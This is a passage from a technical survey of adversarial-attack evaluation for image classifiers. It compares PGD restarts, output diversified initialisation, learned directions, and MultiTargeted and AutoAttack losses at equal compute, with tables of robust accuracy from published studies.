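| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 5% |
| **CIFAR-10, 100 runs** | | | | |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 76% |
| Adversarial training, half the images | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 9% |
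| Adversarial training, all images | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 12% |
| **Tiny ImageNet, 100 runs** | | | | |
| Adversarial logit pairing, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 64% |
| Adversarial training, all images | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, restarts lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained models by less than a point, compared with 4.7 points on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues used ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit, so one tuned run had already broken most of the images. Restarts broke a larger share of the images that survived than on MNIST, with a hundredth as many runs, but the counts are small, at seven and nine images. The contrast between training methods is clearer. Restarts broke most of the surviving images on the models that relied on logit regularisation and a small minority on the adversarially trained ones.

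The shape of the loss surface explains this contrast. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two random directions. On the regularised models, the surface was distorted and could contain many local maxima. A PGD run climbs to a nearby peak, and many of these peaks are too low to change the predicted label. On an adversarially trained model, different starts tend to reach peaks of similar height, so another start rarely changes the outcome.

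They also recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images under clean logit pairing. On some images, only a good starting point led to a high loss. They marked −ln(0.1), about 2.3, as the loss above which a mistake is guaranteed, because the true class then has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. An evaluator can plot the same losses from a few dozen runs on a sample of images. A wide spread of final losses on individual images suggests that restarts could matter.

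This distortion is an unusual form of gradient masking because restarts help against it. The gradients correctly point toward the nearest peak, and enough starts will eventually find a higher one. Restarts are of little use when gradients vanish or don't exist.

The usual check for masking could easily miss this problem. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs on random trial inputs. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, one run of SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, well below the 70.6% left by default PGD. That gap would correctly raise suspicion. But one tuned run of PGD left 39.0%, so after tuning, the gradient-based attack was stronger than SPSA, as it should be on a model with useful gradients. Restarts were needed to remove a further 34 points of accuracy.

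These results don't show what restarts would achieve on an ordinary budget. On MNIST, 10,000 runs of 200 steps take up to two million gradient evaluations per image, while a budget of 1,000 evaluations allows only five such runs. A 95% chance of breaking an image requires a per-run success probability of only 0.03% with 10,000 runs, but 45% with five. Mosbach and colleagues report no results for intermediate numbers of restarts, so the 25-point drop under clean logit pairing could have come mostly from the first few runs or mostly from the last few thousand.

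### Tune one run, then restart

Gowal and colleagues say the trade-off between restarts and steps is unclear when compute is limited. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning the optimiser, surrogate loss and step size with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the budget allows.

The evidence supports tuning the attack before adding restarts. In Carmon and colleagues' grid, changing the step size from 0.005 to 0.01 lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points in 20-step runs, with no extra computation per run. Going from 2 to 20 runs lowered it by 0.4 points and used ten times the budget. Restarts are a poor substitute for tuning because every restart has the same step limits. For example, the default MNIST attack in Mosbach and colleagues' tests took 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels, so each run could move a pixel value by at most 102 levels, while the allowed range was 153 levels wide.

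The rule is less helpful for choosing a split, because it doesn't include a way to set K. An evaluator who keeps a default of 20 steps and uses the rest of the budget for restarts may do worse than one who makes fewer, longer runs. Tuning K on a single run doesn't show how to split the budget either, since a well-designed longer run will almost always do at least as well as a shorter one. A fairer test compares one run of 2K steps with two runs of K steps, which use the same total number of steps. If the longer run breaks more images, the evaluator can double K and repeat the comparison.

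Tuning on one run can also favour the wrong settings, because a single run's success rate doesn't determine how much restarts help. The last few candidate settings are therefore worth comparing with several restarts each. The published comparisons don't show how often this would change the choice.

The rule works best if the evaluator also tunes the run length at equal compute and checks the best settings with restarts. The restarts will then add little on most adversarially trained models, but they are still worth including because the evaluator may not know in advance whether the model's loss surface is smooth.

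### Repeated attempts on a randomised model

Restarts can exaggerate an attack's success if the model is random. Suppose noise alone makes the model misclassify an unperturbed image with probability q on each forward pass. If the evaluator checks the label N times and counts any mistake as a success, the image counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ even if the attack does nothing. N can be much larger than the number of restarts. A test that checks the label after every step of ten 100-step runs makes 1,000 checks. With q = 0.1%, noise alone then breaks the image 63% of the time, compared with 1% if the evaluator checks only the last step of each run.

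The defence that Addepalli and colleagues propose has this kind of randomness. It adds noise to the network's internal features, classifies 100 noisy versions and takes a majority vote. It can also decline to classify an image if the votes are too divided. Voting makes mistakes rarer, but Addepalli and colleagues estimated that an image the model supposedly classifies correctly could still get the wrong label up to 0.45% of the time. For an image at that upper limit, ten checks would produce at least one false success 4.4% of the time, and 1,000 checks would almost guarantee one.

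They solve this by drawing one set of noise vectors and using it for every attack on the image. The model then produces the same output for the same input, so a mistake has to come from the perturbation. With the noise fixed, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.61% after one run of 100 steps, 54.55% after one run of 1,000 steps and 54.57% after ten runs of 100. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 29.16%, 29.08% and 29.01%. Restarts therefore added as little here as they did on the model without randomness.

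If the noise is fixed, the attack may find a perturbation that works only against those particular noise vectors. If the deployed model will draw new noise each time, the evaluator can retest every successful perturbation on fresh draws and compare the model's error rates on the perturbed and unperturbed images, which takes only forward passes.

Averaging gradients over the noise did not make the attack stronger on this model, so it was a poor use of the budget. On CIFAR-10, PGD left 54.00% accuracy with one gradient per step, 54.40% with an average of 10, and 54.60% with an average of 100. Using 100 gradients per step instead of one adds as much computation as 99 more restarts.

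### Do restarts change which model looks best?

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to rank models by robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 10-step attacks with one restart and with five restarts ranked 20 models almost identically. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

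These were pretrained image encoders, most of them without any adversarial training, each with a simple classifier added. Huang and colleagues ranked them by "drift", which is how much further the iterative attack lowers the model's margin than a single step does, relative to the drop that the gradient at the original image predicts. They ran the stated number of restarts at each of two step sizes, so they compared two runs with ten.

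Agreement on this measure is little evidence about whether restarts break more images. Huang and colleagues took each model's median drift over all the images, and restarts mostly matter for a minority of images with low success probabilities. Several percent of the images could break on the extra runs without moving the median much. Across 42 encoders, drift with five restarts also correlated more strongly than drift with one restart (0.811 versus 0.717) with the accuracy that models later lost when the attack grew from 10 to 200 steps.

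Rankings also don't show how far accuracy can fall. With five restarts throughout, going from 10 to 200 steps lowered accuracy on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 60.1% to 8.4%, while another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which models' accuracy would fall sharply (correlation −0.006). Drift after 10 steps was a much better predictor. On the 20-encoder subset, it had a correlation of 0.914 with drift after 200 steps and 0.884 with the increase in drift from 10 to 200 steps.

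These collapses show that 10-step runs were far too short for some encoders, which may be one reason extra restarts changed so little. At the smaller of the two step sizes, a tenth of ε, ten steps can cover only half the width of the allowed ball. Huang and colleagues did not test whether 2,000 gradient evaluations in longer runs would have done as much damage as 200 short runs. The four adversarially robust encoders in the study lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, but the perturbation limit was small enough to leave them a large margin.

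A very large number of restarts can reverse the ranking of two models. In Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST tests, a model that combined adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing had 93.8% accuracy after one tuned run, compared with 92.7% for a model with adversarial training alone. After 10,000 runs, the combined model had 85.7% and the other had 88.0%. The final gap is only 23 images out of 1,000, but the stronger attack did not confirm the improvement from logit pairing that a single run suggested.

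## Using a few steps to find more varied starting points

Random starts differ in their pixels but produce nearly the same outputs, so most restarts repeat much the same attack. Output diversified initialisation (ODI) uses the first few gradient steps of each run to find starts whose outputs differ more.

### Different pixels, similar outputs

Tashiro and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network, drew ten starting points around each of 100 images, and calculated the average distance between the resulting logit vectors. The distance was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 6.41 for ODI starts, about 17 times as large.

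Two ordinary PGD steps from random starts gave an average distance of only 0.43, so gradient steps alone don't produce variety. Every PGD run maximizes the same loss from nearly the same outputs, so the outputs stay close together as they change.

They also compared the margin loss at 100 starts of each kind for a single image. The losses at the uniform starts clustered around −1.0, so the correct class led the strongest wrong class by about one logit at nearly all of them. The losses at the ODI starts were much more spread out, and so were the losses after the attack. The attack succeeds if any run ends with a positive margin loss, so a wider spread can help even if the average run is no better.

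Starting farther from the original image adds little variety by itself. In the linear approximation, a random corner of the box changes the loss by only 1/55 as much as a full attack on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1/96 for a uniform start. Changing the outputs substantially requires moving thousands of pixel values in coordinated directions, which the gradient provides. However, Sriramanan and colleagues report that starting GAMA at a random corner helped their 100-step attack.

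### How ODI chooses a start

Each run with ODI has four stages.

1. Draw a random starting image from the ε-ball, as in plain PGD.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the C classes. Together the weights form the direction w.
3. Take S steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, w·f(x).
4. Take K attack steps on the surrogate loss from the resulting image.

The initialisation steps follow the rule

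$$v(x) = \frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top f(x)\big)}{\lVert \nabla_x\big(w^\top f(x)\big) \rVert_2}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(v(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

This is a PGD step with w·f(x) in place of the loss. Dividing by the gradient's length has no effect here because the sign function discards the length. The division does matter under an ℓ2 limit, where ODI omits the sign function.

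Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and the random weights are 0.9, −0.6 and 0.1. On a photograph of a dog, the initialisation steps raise the cat score and lower the dog score, so they work almost like an attack aimed at "cat". On a photograph of a cat, steps with the same weights make the network more confident in the right answer. ODI does not use the true label, so it keeps both kinds of start.

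The default is S = 2 with a step size η equal to ε, which is just enough to cross the ball.

### The test at equal compute

Tashiro and colleagues compared plain PGD runs of k steps with runs of two ODI steps followed by k − 2 attack steps. Both attacks used the margin loss and 20 runs per image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. The ImageNet model was an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with layers that filter noise from its internal features. The table gives average robust accuracy over three trials.

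| Dataset | Steps per run, k | Most gradient evaluations per image | Plain PGD | PGD with ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 800 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 400 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 1,000 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

On CIFAR-10, using a tenth of the attack steps to find more varied starting points made the attack succeed on another 161 of the 10,000 test images. These results varied by only about 0.02 percentage points between trials, so chance can't explain the gain. The gain was 12 images in a sample of 1,000 on ImageNet and 10 images in 10,000 on MNIST.

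Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST gained least because its network is less nonlinear, so varying the pixels already does more to vary the outputs. The settings may also have contributed. After initialisation, the attack had 38 steps of 0.02, which could move a pixel value by at most 0.76, and the allowed range was 0.6 wide. A run that started near the wrong corner therefore had few steps left for corrections after crossing that range. When Tashiro and colleagues later tuned the MNIST attack, they replaced the two ODI steps of 0.3 with 50 steps of 0.05 because they considered 0.3 unsuitable for exploring such a large ball.

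Comparing attacks of equal length doesn't show whether plain PGD would have done as well with a different split between restarts and iterations. Another result on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model suggests it would not. Tashiro and colleagues cite 44.51% accuracy under Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD, with 180 runs of 1,000 steps. ODI reduced accuracy to 44.45% with at most 400 gradient evaluations.

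ODI also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With ten restarts, it reduced the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet, and only from 2.27 to 2.25 on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues did not shorten these attacks to offset the ODI steps, but each run has hundreds or thousands of iterations, so two more hardly affect the budget.

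### Two initialisation steps are enough

More ODI steps don't seem to help. Tashiro and colleagues varied the number of steps S from 2 to 16 and the step size from ε/8 to ε, leaving out combinations of the two that could not cross the ball. They repeated each test five times on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 runs per image.

| S | Step sizes tested | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
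| 2 | ε | 44.46% |
| 4 | ε/2, ε | 44.42–44.47% |
| 8 | ε/4, ε/2, ε | 44.42–44.47% |
| 16 | ε/8, ε/4, ε/2, ε | 44.44–44.46% |

The largest difference between any two settings was 0.05 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeats of most single settings.

Tashiro and colleagues don't specify whether the extra ODI steps replaced attack steps. If they did, a 20-step run with S = 16 would have had only four attack steps of 2/255, enough to cross half the ball. Such a run would be unlikely to do as well as one with 18 attack steps. More likely, the attack kept its 18 steps, and each run with S = 16 took 34 gradient evaluations instead of 20. In that case, using 70% more compute didn't improve the attack.

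S = 2 is the sensible choice on either reading. In some tests, Liu and colleagues used ten initialisation steps before 30 attack steps, making each run 40 steps long. Cutting S to 2 would shorten each run to 32 steps, so a budget for five runs would cover six. A single ODI step of size 2ε could also cross the ball, but the test did not include it.

### Why ODI needs several runs

The first ODI run sometimes breaks fewer images than the first plain run. With ten classes, the true class has a positive weight in half of all draws and the highest weight in a tenth. In these draws, the initialisation steps tend to move the image away from misclassification, and the attack has to undo that movement with fewer steps. Other draws can lead to a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly.

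More runs make up for the bad draws. As a hypothetical example, suppose a test set contains 300 images that every plain PGD run breaks but each ODI run breaks with probability 80%. Another 200 images never break under plain PGD, but each ODI run breaks them with probability 15%.

| Runs | Broken by plain PGD | Broken with ODI, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 270 |
| 2 | 300 | 344 |
| 20 | 300 | 492 |

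A single ODI run misses 60 images from the first group, but a few more runs recover nearly all of them. Plain restarts add nothing in this example because their runs are too alike.

Four runs seem to be enough in practice for ODI to outperform plain PGD. Liu and colleagues attacked 47 robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with four runs of 25 steps, and ODI reduced accuracy more than plain PGD on all of them, by a median of about 0.9 points. It is unclear from their description whether the two ODI steps were included in the 25, but the extra compute would be at most 8%.

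Some figures in that comparison look unreliable. On two of the models, the ODI attack broke more images than a longer ODI attack did elsewhere in the same paper. Gaps of a few tenths of a point on a single model therefore mean little, but the same method did better on every model.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Accuracy under ODI was at most about two points lower than under plain PGD on 42 of the 47 models, and between 5 and 33 points lower on the other five. The largest difference was on a network trained with manifold regularisation, which penalises changes in the network's outputs between nearby inputs. Its accuracy was 52.77% under plain PGD and 19.73% under ODI. AutoAttack, with a much larger budget, reduced it to 1.35%, so even the ODI result seriously overestimated the network's robustness.

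Tashiro and colleagues had seen the same pattern on six defences published in 2019. They gave plain PGD and PGD with ODI 20 runs each, with 20 steps per run, counting the ODI steps. On five of the defences, ODI lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 points more than plain PGD. The sixth was feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that creates perturbations by pushing images' internal features apart instead of raising the loss on their labels. Its accuracy was 59.69% after one plain run and 56.49% after 20, but replacing two steps in each of the 20 runs with ODI steps lowered it by another 17 points, to 39.52%.

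Switching from plain PGD to ODI changed the ranking of the defences. Feature scattering fell from third of the six to last, and the top two models swapped places, so an evaluator who used only plain restarts would have recommended the wrong model.

### The claim of 50 times less compute

Tashiro and colleagues also tuned ODI to compete with the strongest published attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. They report that it outperformed the MultiTargeted attack, which aims each run at a different wrong class, with a fiftieth of the computation. The table shows the budgets behind this claim. Both comparison attacks come from Gowal and colleagues.

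| Attack | Runs × steps per run | Most gradient evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODI, default settings | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| ODI, tuned | 20 × 150 | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| PGD, tuned | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.03% |

MultiTargeted's budget is 60 times that of tuned ODI, somewhat more than the paper states. But besides changing the initialisation, which took 10 ODI steps, the tuned attack used 140 attack steps per run and replaced the fixed step size of 2/255 with a schedule that started at 8/255 and fell tenfold after each third of the attack. Tashiro and colleagues don't report testing that schedule with plain random starts. Extra ODI steps made almost no difference in the sensitivity test, so the improvement from 44.45% to 44.00% probably came from the longer runs and the new schedule.

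The ratio also depends on where Gowal and colleagues stopped. They gave MultiTargeted 180,000 evaluations, but it may have come close to 44.03% long before using them all. The final results differ by three images in 10,000. The comparison does show that 3,000 gradient evaluations are enough to match a result that had previously taken up to 180,000.

The row with default settings is better evidence for the initialisation itself, because the other differences in settings mostly favour plain PGD. The default attack used short runs and a fixed step size, while plain PGD was carefully tuned and had 450 times the budget, yet the two results differ by only 0.06 points.

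On MNIST, the saving was much smaller. Tuned ODI reduced accuracy to 88.13% with up to a million gradient evaluations per image, and tuned PGD reduced it to 88.21% with 1.8 million. ODI used the Adam optimiser and the step-size schedule from which Gowal and colleagues usually begin their own tuning. The two attacks therefore appear to have used similar optimisers and schedules, and ODI succeeded on eight more images in 10,000 with a little over half the compute.

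### Learning which directions work

ODI draws its directions in the same way for every model, but Liu and colleagues found that the directions that led to successful attacks were not evenly spread. On most models, these directions tended to have a negative weight for the true class and a positive weight for the class the network ended up choosing, so the initialisation steps were already moving the input towards that misclassification.

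A few models showed a different pattern. For feature scattering and two other defences, successful directions tended to raise the scores of both the true class and the eventual wrong class. For the model with manifold regularisation, they raised the true class's score and lowered the wrong class's, so the best starts first moved away from misclassification. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking is the cause. If following the gradients near the original image doesn't produce an adversarial example, starting where the network is more confident may still work better.

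Adaptive direction initialisation, or ADI, is the part of their A³ attack that learns these tendencies during the test. The first run on each image uses ordinary ODI. ADI collects the directions that led to success in a set W, adds up the weights for each component c, and keeps the sign of the sum:

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\Big)$$

Later runs build their directions from these signs. ADI draws the true class's weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if its sign is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. It then picks one wrong class at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, according to its sign. It draws the remaining weights at random between −1 and 1 to keep the starts varied.

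Liu and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by running three attacks on 11 CIFAR-10 models: ADI, ordinary ODI and ADI with its directions reversed. They gave each attack five runs with 10 initialisation steps and 30 attack steps. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Reversed directions | Random directions (ODI) | Learned directions (ADI) |
|---|---|---|---|
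| Carmon and colleagues' model | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| MART | 56.86% | 56.58% | 56.48% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Manifold regularisation | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

Learned directions did best and reversed directions did worst on all 11 models. The three attacks take the same number of steps, so the direction must account for the difference. But ADI's gain over ODI is small on ordinary adversarially trained models. ADI lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points more than ODI on the seven models that plain PGD already measures fairly well, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points more on the last four models in the table.

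Liu and colleagues designed ADI after studying the successful directions on most of these models, which could have inflated the results. On the three of the 11 models not in those studies, ADI gained 0.15, 0.17 and 0.76 points, in line with the rest. With 100 attack steps per run instead of 30, the gain over ODI was at most 0.15 points on three ordinary models and 0.64 on feature scattering.

Random directions are therefore good enough for most tests, and they keep each image's result independent of the others.

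### Starts near a boundary

Another way to use initialisation steps is to move towards the nearest mistake instead of in a random direction. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack*, do this with the features that the network feeds into its last layer. That layer is linear, so the distance from an image's features to the boundary between the true class y and another class j has an exact formula:

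$$D_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert W_y - W_j \rVert_2}$$

Here z is a logit and W is the list of weights the last layer uses for a class. The initialisation steps reduce the smallest of these distances, and each run still begins from a random point.

Yang and colleagues correctly counted initialisation steps as part of the attack budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared four runs of 25 plain steps with four runs of 5 initialisation steps and 20 attack steps. Adding initialisation lowered accuracy further on every model, by between 0.7 and 16 points. The size of these gains is doubtful, though, because the basic figures in their table don't match those in other papers. For one large network, Yang and colleagues report 86.78% accuracy without any attack, while Liu and colleagues report 91.10%.

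The formula also shows that these steps are close to ordinary attack steps. Its numerator is the logit gap used in the margin loss, so the method in effect takes five large steps of size ε on a rescaled margin loss, then runs the usual attack. A better loss or step size could explain part of the gain. Yang and colleagues did not compare the method with ODI, so their results don't show whether starts near a boundary are better than varied ones.

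### Warm starts and screening

A warm start begins an attack from the result of one that needs less computation. Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, tried two kinds under an ℓ2 limit. One began PGD from a single-step attack on the same model, and the other from a single-step attack on an ordinary, non-robust model. Neither changed robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, as the tiny spread of outputs after two PGD steps would suggest. A variant of PGD that restricts the perturbation to a simpler, low-rank form did benefit slightly.

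Language models may be different. In 100-step attacks in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), using the same initial text for every prompt instead of a warm start cut the success rate by more than half. However, a fair comparison would also have to count the computation used to produce the warm start.

An evaluator could also draw many random points, check the loss at each with a forward pass, and attack from the best one. A rough calculation suggests that this is a poor use of the budget. In the linear approximation, the best of 100 random points on a CIFAR-10 image would beat the average by less than 3% (about 2.5/96) of an attack's full effect. The 100 forward passes take about as much compute as 50 gradient evaluations, while a single attack step of ε/4 achieves nearly a quarter of the full effect in the same approximation.

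Random points produce such similar outputs that screening them offers little choice. Screening could still help if a slightly higher starting loss were a good sign that a run would succeed.

### Variety inside the run

An attack can also explore different outputs without separate initialisation steps. In GAMA's early steps, an extra loss term partly replaces ODI while the attack is already optimising the margin loss.

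One long run with a loss that encourages exploration can match several short runs from varied starts. On the TRADES WideResNet-34, one 100-step run of GAMA left 53.29% accuracy in Sriramanan and colleagues' tests. Four 25-step runs with ODI, which used at most eight additional gradient evaluations, left 53.31% in Liu and colleagues' tests. On six other models that appear in both papers, the attacks were within 0.4 points of each other, and neither was consistently better.

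Conjugate-gradient attacks also need random starts less. Yamamura and colleagues compared a single 500-step run of ACG with five 100-step runs, using a new random start for each run after the first. The success rates were almost the same. They conclude that the variety in ACG's search comes from its update directions. ODI's largest measured gains are over plain PGD, which lacks both varied update directions and a loss that rewards new outputs. An evaluator who already uses GAMA or ACG should therefore expect a smaller benefit from adding ODI.

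## Giving each restart a different target class or loss

Restarts can also optimize different objectives. In an ordinary run, the margin loss compares the true class with whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The model's outputs are nearly the same across random starts, so this wrong class is usually the same in every run. Yamamura and colleagues found that it also rarely changes during an APGD run.

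The MultiTargeted attack, which Gowal and colleagues introduced, picks one wrong class t for each run and maximises only the gap between that class and the true class y:

$$\hat{L}(z, y) = z_t - z_y$$

Each restart targets the next wrong class. Any wrong label still counts as a success, so the attack measures the same robust accuracy as before.

### Two runs in one dimension

Gowal and colleagues' earlier example with a single input value shows the difference. Suppose the attack may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, the true class is 0, and the two logit gaps are as follows (the numbers are hypothetical, but the shape follows their example):

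$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.8\,\delta - 1, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.2\,\delta - 1$$

Class 1 gains on the correct class as δ rises, but is still 0.2 behind at δ = 1. Class 2 gains as δ falls and is 0.2 ahead at δ = −1, so the network can be wrong only at the left end. The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A plain run that starts to the right of 0 climbs to the right end and stays there. Half of all starts fail this way, so two plain runs succeed only 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each class, always succeed because the run aimed at class 2 moves left from any start.

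In a harder version, class 2 leads over so little of the interval that two plain runs succeed only 25% of the time. Each plain run then has a 13% chance of success, so an evaluator would need 21 of them for a 95% chance, while two targeted runs are still enough.

Gowal and colleagues then repeated the experiment a million times with random linear classifiers. With three classes and two runs, plain PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the breakable inputs. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. With more classes, plain PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. A robust model leaves few wrong classes within reach, so targeting should help most on the models that are hardest to break.

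### When targeting is guaranteed to work

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible perturbation if three conditions hold:

- the network is linear on the allowed set, so that f(x′) = Wx′ + b for every allowed image x′
- the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a box does
- the attack makes at least one run for each of the C − 1 wrong classes.

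The proof also takes for granted that each run has enough steps to reach its maximum. It works because the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \ne y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \ne y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y)$$

This equation holds for any network, but linearity makes each search on the right-hand side easy, because a linear function on a convex set has no local maxima below the global maximum where a run could get stuck. The margin loss of the same network is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have a separate local maximum for each wrong class.

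Deep networks are not linear, so Gowal and colleagues consider the set of all outputs that the allowed images can produce. A linear network turns the box of allowed images into a convex set of outputs, but a nonlinear network can bend or dent that set. Even a run that targets one class may then stop at a point where every small change makes the gap worse, although a better output exists on the far side of a dent.

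Plain PGD can even do better in such cases. Gowal and colleagues constructed an example with two input values and a non-convex allowed set, where PGD reaches the best perturbation from more starting points with the margin loss than with the targeted losses. Shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

A convex set of outputs is not enough for the guarantee, either. As a single pixel value varies, a logit gap takes every value in some interval, which is a convex set, but the gap may still have many local maxima.

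### Targeted and plain runs at equal compute

To compare the attacks fairly, Gowal and colleagues gave both the same number of gradient evaluations. If plain PGD makes R runs of K₁ steps, and MultiTargeted makes r runs of K₂ steps at each of T targets, the condition is

$$K_1 \times R = K_2 \times r \times T$$

Each run used 200 steps, and each target got 20 runs. Two targets took 8,000 gradient evaluations, the same as 40 plain runs, and nine took 36,000, the same as 180. Plain PGD was tuned by grid search while MultiTargeted kept fixed settings, so the design favoured plain PGD.

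On four robust CIFAR-10 models, plain PGD stopped improving as the number of restarts grew, and MultiTargeted reduced accuracy further on all four. With only two targets, MultiTargeted was already clearly stronger on every model except Mądry and colleagues'. One run per target also did better than hundreds of plain restarts.

On three ImageNet models, with ε = 16/255, MultiTargeted was stronger than plain PGD when it used two or more targets. A ResNet-152 with noise-filtering layers appeared more robust than a standard ResNet-152 under plain PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

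The longest tests used runs of 1,000 steps. In the last column of this table, an image counts as broken if plain PGD, MultiTargeted or a mixture of the two broke it.

| Model | Most gradient evaluations, plain or targeted | Plain PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
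| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

The CIFAR-10 gaps of 46 and 63 images are comparable to the gains from using far more compute. On Mądry and colleagues' model, tuned PGD with ten runs of 20 steps lowered robust accuracy to 45.18%. Using 900 times as much compute lowered it by 0.67 points, and switching to targeted losses lowered it by another 0.46 with no further increase in compute. On the TRADES model, 180 times as much compute lowered robust accuracy by 0.35 points, and targeting lowered it by 0.63.

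The mixed attack alternates between the nine targeted losses and the margin loss. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, using up to 200,000 gradient evaluations. Tashiro and colleagues compared ODI with this result, so the budget in their comparison was slightly larger than the 180,000 evaluations usually cited for MultiTargeted.

### Why plain restarts won on MNIST

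Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal on MNIST to a less linear network. To measure linearity, they computed the gradient of every logit at 100 random points around each of ten test images and found the singular values of the matrix of gradients. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, nearly all the gradients lie along the same line. The singular values were more concentrated for their CIFAR-10 models than for their MNIST models.

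This measure is only indirect, because it ignores changes in the gradient's length and sign. A function that rose and fell like a wave along one direction would look perfectly linear.

A comparison of three MNIST models gives some support to the explanation. The smallest network was also the most linear.

| MNIST model | Plain PGD, 180,000 evaluations | MultiTargeted, 180,000 | MultiTargeted, 1,620,000 |
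|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

At equal compute, targeting worked better only on the small network. That network was also much less robust than the others, so linearity may not fully explain the result.

On the two larger networks, MultiTargeted needed nine times the compute to come close to plain PGD. This makes sense if success depends on a lucky starting point, since the attack divides its runs among nine classes and may be unable to reach most of them. Suppose a plain run and a targeted run aimed at the right class each have a 0.1% chance of success. Then 1,800 plain runs break the image with probability 83.5%. If MultiTargeted splits the same 1,800 runs evenly, it aims 200 at the right class, and those succeed with probability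 18.1%.

### Five untargeted runs against nine targeted ones

Croce and Hein found the same contrast between datasets when they chose the attacks for AutoAttack. They compared five untargeted runs of APGD with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. All the runs had 100 steps and used a form of the DLR loss. The targeted form is

$$\hat{L} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

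where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The average in the denominator is there because dividing by the gap to the third logit alone would fix the loss at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third.

Targeted attacks left lower accuracy than untargeted ones on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the median difference was 2.75 points, and on three of them it was more than 11. The exception among the 36 was a model on which the gradient-free Square Attack beat both versions by more than 10 points, a sign of gradient masking. On the nine MNIST models, targeting did worse in six cases, better in two and equally well in one.

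The untargeted attack used 500 steps and the targeted attack used 900, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. The untargeted DLR loss was also a weak baseline on some models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, five runs with that loss reduced accuracy to 46.03%, but a single run with cross-entropy reduced it to 44.75%. Nine targeted runs reduced it to 44.28%, so most of the apparent gain on this model could come from the choice of untargeted loss.

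The extra 400 steps probably matter less. On the TRADES model, targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 53.10% in 900 steps, while Gowal and colleagues' plain PGD reduced it only to 53.70% in 180,000.

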